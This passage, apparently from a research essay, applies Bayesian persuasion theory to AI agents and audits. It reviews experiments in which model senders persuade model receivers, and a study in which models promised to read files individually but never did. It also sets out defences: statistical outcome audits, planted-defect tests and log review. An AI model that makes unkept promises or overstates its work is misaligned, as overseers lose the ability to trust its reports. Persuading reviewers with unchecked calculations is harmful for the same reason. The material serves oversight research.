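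If 30 of 100 cars are good and the buyer's threshold is 0.5, a seller can admit to lying about at most 43 percent (three in seven) of the bad cars and still persuade the buyer. But this statement is cheap talk, because nothing holds the seller to it. A seller who lies about every bad car can still state 43 percent, and buyers who believe it will buy all 100 cars.

It still worked on models. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the sender and model receivers that had instructions about Bayesian persuasion, messages that spelled out the calculation were accepted in 98 percent of 1,000 scenarios. Simple appeals to the receiver's preferences were accepted in 21 percent. If the 98 percent covers only favorable messages, it fits the theory, since a rational receiver accepts all of them. If it covers all proposals, good and bad, a rate that high would be possible only if the prior were almost at the threshold.

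He and colleagues also changed the arithmetic in the messages, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and receiver. Receivers accepted 80 percent of the time when the calculations were correct, 56 percent when they were wrong, and 75 percent when they were irrelevant to the decision, so they were better at noticing errors than irrelevance. The researchers then tripled the receiver's loss from a bad outcome, which should make a rational receiver much harder to persuade. The success rate of messages with calculations fell from 96 percent to 31 percent, while that of messages telling the same story in everyday language fell only from 58 percent to 50 percent.

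*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the sender's advantage comes from making the first offer, not from her information. The payoffs in its bargaining problem match a prior of 1/3 and a threshold of 1/2. If the test passes a share x of bad proposals, the sender gets (1 + 2x)/3 and the receiver gets (1 − 2x)/3. The sender prefers x = 1/2, which gives her 2/3 and the receiver nothing, while the receiver prefers x = 0, which gives each of them 1/3.

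The researchers used language models to work out what rational players would do in 87 settings, running each 12 times. They first screened five models on the 62 settings with known solutions. Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 passed, with answers that had correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 with the theory. In repeated persuasion, when the same side always made the offer, o3's proposer took 0.66 of the available 0.67. When the two sides took turns, whoever made the final offer got 0.49 on average. The researchers told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the experiment tests the logic of bargaining more than it predicts actual behavior.

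The engineer can usually set his standard before the agent starts by writing it into the agent's instructions. For example, he can say that he will reject any change that comes without a log of every test run. He can also have software block such changes automatically, so that the standard holds even if he is later tempted to relax it, as the judge who announced a standard of 0.75 was tempted to convict at 0.6.

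### What model receivers show about people

One message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48. The two models differ so much that neither figure is a good estimate of how far a person would move. He et al. also found that small models tend to accept too readily, which inflates a sender's success rate.

The researchers checked their results with people only indirectly. Cheng and You asked 45 people, whom nobody had tried to persuade, to judge 149 conversations, and the model receiver's changes of opinion were mostly reasonable in direction and size. He and colleagues had 25 AI researchers compare pairs of messages, and they preferred the ones built on Bayesian persuasion 63 percent of the time. These 25 tended to prefer the everyday stories, while model judges tended to prefer the calculations. Some of the 25 said the calculations seemed authoritative even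 when they hadn't fully checked them.

None of these experiments had people accept or reject proposals, with something at stake, based on evidence that a model had selected. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) proposes adding explicit models of human decision-making to make simulated receivers more realistic, which implies that simulations without them fall short.

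Model receivers are still useful for comparing senders under the same conditions and for seeing what a training reward produces. They are also the right subjects when a model makes the decision, as when a company lets one AI system approve another's work. In that case, the experimenter can test the actual receiver any number of times.

### Does approval training create a persuasion scheme?

Shin claims that training shapes a model's statements into the kind of signal that Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender would choose, because raters reward text that makes them believe the model followed their instructions. The claim takes up one paragraph, and none of the paper's 13 experiments tests it directly, though some of their results count against it.

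In the 60 sessions with a plain request, the models agreed at least 90 percent of the time to read the files individually, but never did. A rational reader learns nothing from a promise that models almost always make and never keep. In the model's terms, p is zero, so the highest possible approval rate, p/q, is also zero. Anyone who believed these promises must have overestimated how often models keep them. This is the naive buyer's mistake, which Bayesian persuasion assumes the receiver doesn't make.

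Shin also had nine people classify sessions from the text alone. A majority correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin takes this as evidence that text can't reveal the behavior behind it. But if the text had persuaded the raters that the models complied, they would have labeled these 15 sessions correctly. They seem more confused or distrustful than persuaded, and they agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance.

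The paper's two theorems support weaker conclusions than Shin draws from them. One is that when the reward depends only on text, two versions of a model can earn the same reward while one serves the user better. So the reward gives the model no incentive to follow the procedure, but the theorem doesn't show that it gives an incentive to deviate. The other theorem is that a reader of the text can't recover the part of the behavior that the text doesn't predict, which is close to true by definition. The size of that part is an empirical question. Model judges reading the same text classified 40 to 53 percent of sessions correctly on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three categories.

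Shin's best evidence is that compliance varied by task. The models followed instructions 97 percent of the time when told to record a reason for each decision, 4 percent when told to mask private data before analyzing it, and never when told to read files individually. Shin attributes this to what raters reward. But recording reasons means writing text, which models do anyway. A single correction also produced compliance in all 30 sessions. Settling the question would require comparing the same model before and after approval training.

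*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* comes closer to such a test, and it supports the more limited claim that rewarding a model for persuasion gives it the sender's bias. The reward doesn't make the model's rule visible or its results genuine. For now, most of the evidence fits a sender who uses cheap talk on people who believe too much of it.

### Checking later outcomes

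The engineer may never learn the agent's rule, but he can often find out whether the changes he accepted worked. Suppose the agent's evidence just meets his threshold, so half of the accepted changes are good. He wants 75 percent to be good, as they would be under an announced standard of 0.75. He picks 30 accepted changes at random and has someone other than the agent record whether each worked. He keeps using the agent only if at least 20 of them worked.

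The number 30 comes from a standard formula. To tell a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.75, with a 5 percent chance of passing a system that should fail and a 90 percent chance of passing one that should pass, he needs about

((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 1.282 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.25)² ≈ 30

outcomes. The exact chances of finding at least 20 successes in 30 are:

| True share of accepted changes that work | Chance of passing the audit |
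|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 75% | 89% |
| 80% | 97% |

Three more outcomes, with a pass mark of 22 out of 33, bring the chance of passing at 75 percent just above 90.

An audit helps the engineer decide whether to keep using a fixed model, but it doesn't improve the model. It also matters to the developer, who can retrain the model and could lose a customer. The audit works as a form of reputation based on a sample instead of a public record. A developer who expects such audits has a reason to aim somewhat above 75 percent, since a system at exactly 75 still fails the audit one time in nine. Developers could also train models by rewarding later success instead of immediate approval, which would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

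The cases in the sample have to be independent. If the 30 changes come in ten groups of three that succeed or fail together, the engineer has only ten outcomes. To keep the error below 5 percent, he would have to require nine successes in ten, and a system with a 75 percent success rate would pass only a quarter of the time. He should also fix the sample size in advance, because checking the tally after every outcome and stopping as soon as it looks good is p-hacking.

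Stricter receivers need more outcomes for the audit. Distinguishing a rate of 80 percent from 90 percent takes about 110 outcomes, and distinguishing 85 percent from 90 percent takes about 380. The audit also doesn't cover good changes that the engineer rejected, unless he tries some of those too.

### When outcomes come too late

Suppose the engineer accepts ten changes a week. If he can see within a week whether a change works, he finishes the audit after about four weeks and 40 accepted changes. If he needs six months to see whether a change works, he will have accepted about 290 by the end of the audit, and 145 of them will be bad if the success rate is 50 percent. With a threshold of 0.5, he is no worse off than if he had rejected everything. A regulator with a threshold of 0.9, who loses 9 on each bad approval and gains 1 on each good one, would have lost 1,160 on the same approvals.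 The developer may also have replaced the model by then, so the audit would describe a system that nobody uses.

Audits of this size can't rule out rare disasters either. Even if all 30 changes work, the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that it is below one in a thousand, the engineer would need about 3,000 outcomes without a failure. If a single bad approval does damage he can't undo, such as releasing customers' private data, learning about it afterwards doesn't help.

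In these cases the engineer can test the agent on proposals whose quality he already knows. Smyth and colleagues did something similar when they planted defects in the files. An agent whose evidence just meets a threshold of 0.5 endorses three in seven bad changes, and one whose evidence just meets a threshold of 0.75 endorses one in seven. The engineer can submit 22 changes he knows are bad and use the agent only if it endorses at most five. An agent that endorses three in seven passes this test 4 percent of the time, and one that endorses one in seven passes 92 percent of the time. He gets the result the same day, but it is reliable only to the extent that his planted changes resemble the real ones.

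The receiver can also check the process instead of the result. Shin reports that automatic scoring of tool-call logs agreed with human reference judgments at least 95 percent of the time. The A/B testing team now reviews finished sessions for signs of p-hacking, such as searches across many time windows, data exclusions made after seeing the results, and experiments that ran longer than planned. These checks can catch a hidden test before the receiver decides, but they won't catch an agent that openly runs every test it reports and chooses easy ones, just as registration doesn't stop a drug company from comparing its drug with an outdated treatment.
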